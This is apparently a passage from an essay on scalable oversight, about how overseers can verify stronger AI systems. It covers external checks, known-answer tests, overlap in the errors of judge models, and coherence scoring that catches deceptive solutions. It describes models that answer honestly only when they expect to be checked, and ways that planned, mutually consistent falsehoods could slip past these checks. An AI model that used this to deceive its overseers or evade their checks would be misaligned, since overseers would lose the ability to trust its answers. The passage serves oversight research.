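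An overseer can meet this condition by running the program herself, taking readings from instruments that the system cannot alter, or recording its forecasts and waiting for the results. These checks do not have to cover every answer, because if many answers depend on one another, a single outside result may expose an error in all of them.

The quality of the input also matters. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested language models on speeding up programs and choosing settings for training other models. In the task where the causes were harder to observe, the models often chose actions that worked but gave coherent, mistaken explanations of why they worked. He defines an "observability gap" as 1 − I(O; C)/H(C), where I(O; C) is the information that observable signals carry about the causes and H(C) is the total uncertainty about the causes.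 The gap is 0 if the signals fully determine the causes and 1 if they carry no information about them. When the gap is near 1, better reasoning cannot make up for the missing information.

This condition is not met when the relevant outcome is too distant or too dangerous to wait for. An overseer who wants to know today whether a new material will be safe in fifty years can take readings of its current state. But she was relying on the system to judge, among other things, whether those readings are relevant to the next fifty years.

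### Sources with some accuracy of their own

The system's answers also need some initial credibility, because in the calculation with witnesses, agreement proved nothing without it. The natural way to establish that the system has some accuracy is to test it on questions whose answers people know.

Contrast-consistent search leaves open which of two opposite labellings is right, because its training sum gives no reason to prefer either. Even a few known answers can help an overseer choose. Suppose the right labelling is correct on 71 per cent of questions and its opposite on 29 per cent. If the overseer checks eleven randomly chosen questions and picks the labelling that gets more of them right, she will choose correctly about 93 per cent of the time.

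Qiu and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to judge a strong model's answers by their coherence under a smaller model that people understand better. This helps if the smaller model is accurate about the subject. If the smaller model has learned a common misconception, answers that correct the misconception will get lower scores.

Accuracy on questions people can check may not carry over to questions they can't. A system might do well at school mathematics and badly at research mathematics, or it might answer honestly only when it predicts that its answer will be checked. The blog experiment shows that a model can be accurate where human judges are poor. But the researchers could confirm this because the bloggers had stated their gender, and many of the questions overseers most want to ask have no recorded answer.

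### Independent errors

Asking a second model helps only if its mistakes differ from the first model's. Suppose two models are each right on 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are right 64 per cent of the time and both wrong 4 per cent, so an answer they agree on has a 0.64/0.68, or about 94 per cent, chance of being correct. If the second model is wrong in 60 per cent of the cases where the first is wrong, this falls to about 86 per cent. If they always make the same errors, it stays at 80 per cent, the same as for one model alone.

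*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduces a measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap, corrected for chance agreement. Models that judged other models' answers favoured models similar to themselves. Mistakes also became more similar as models became more capable, which is a problem for oversight because people rely on it most when the models are capable.

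An overseer can look for judges that different developers built from different data, and measure how much their mistakes overlap before relying on their agreement. She can also keep instances from reading one another's reasoning. Debate between copies of a single model may expose a careless argument, but it is a weak safeguard because the copies share whatever false beliefs the model acquired in training.

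Measuring how often models make the same mistakes requires correct answers. Two models that make different mistakes on an exam may still make the same mistake about a current research question if both learned from the same few papers. When nobody can identify the mistakes, agreement between models could mean either that they found the truth separately or that they took an error from a common source.

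### Questions that could expose an error

A set of answers can be consistent because it avoids everything that would produce a contradiction. For an overseer, Bradley's kind of comprehensiveness means choosing questions whose answers would probably conflict if the system were wrong, which is different from asking many questions.

In Potash's tests, no model had an average gap above 0.055 when the question stated every number in a simple calculation. Nearly all of the models' probabilities also passed the simplest check, that the probabilities of the possible cases add up to 1. But on chains of claims that described the sources only in words, the average gap was 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Thousands of easy checks would have made these two models look far more coherent than they were.

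Comparing answers to related questions can help a weak judge assess a stronger system. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions to problems in applied mathematics, and others meant to be incorrect but convincing. A much smaller model, judging the solutions directly, gave higher probabilities to the deceptive ones. The researchers then scored groups of about five solutions to related problems using the logarithm of Shogenji's measure of coherence, which compares a group's joint probability with the probability it would have if its solutions were independent. The honest solutions scored higher.

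Qiu and colleagues infer that being plausible across many related questions "is equivalent to actually being truthful". That goes too far, since a thorough novelist can make many false statements consistent with one another. Elsewhere, though, they say it is unclear whether the method would catch deception that arises naturally or that someone has trained into a system. A system that planned its false solutions together might leave fewer inconsistencies to find.

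An overseer can make such planning harder by choosing the questions after the system has committed to an answer, drawing them from different subjects, and including some whose answers have consequences she can observe. This works less well when a false answer has few observable consequences. Suppose she asks which of two treaties would have prevented a war. The system can name the wrong treaty and still describe the armies, the leaders and the course of the war correctly, because the war happened with neither treaty in force.
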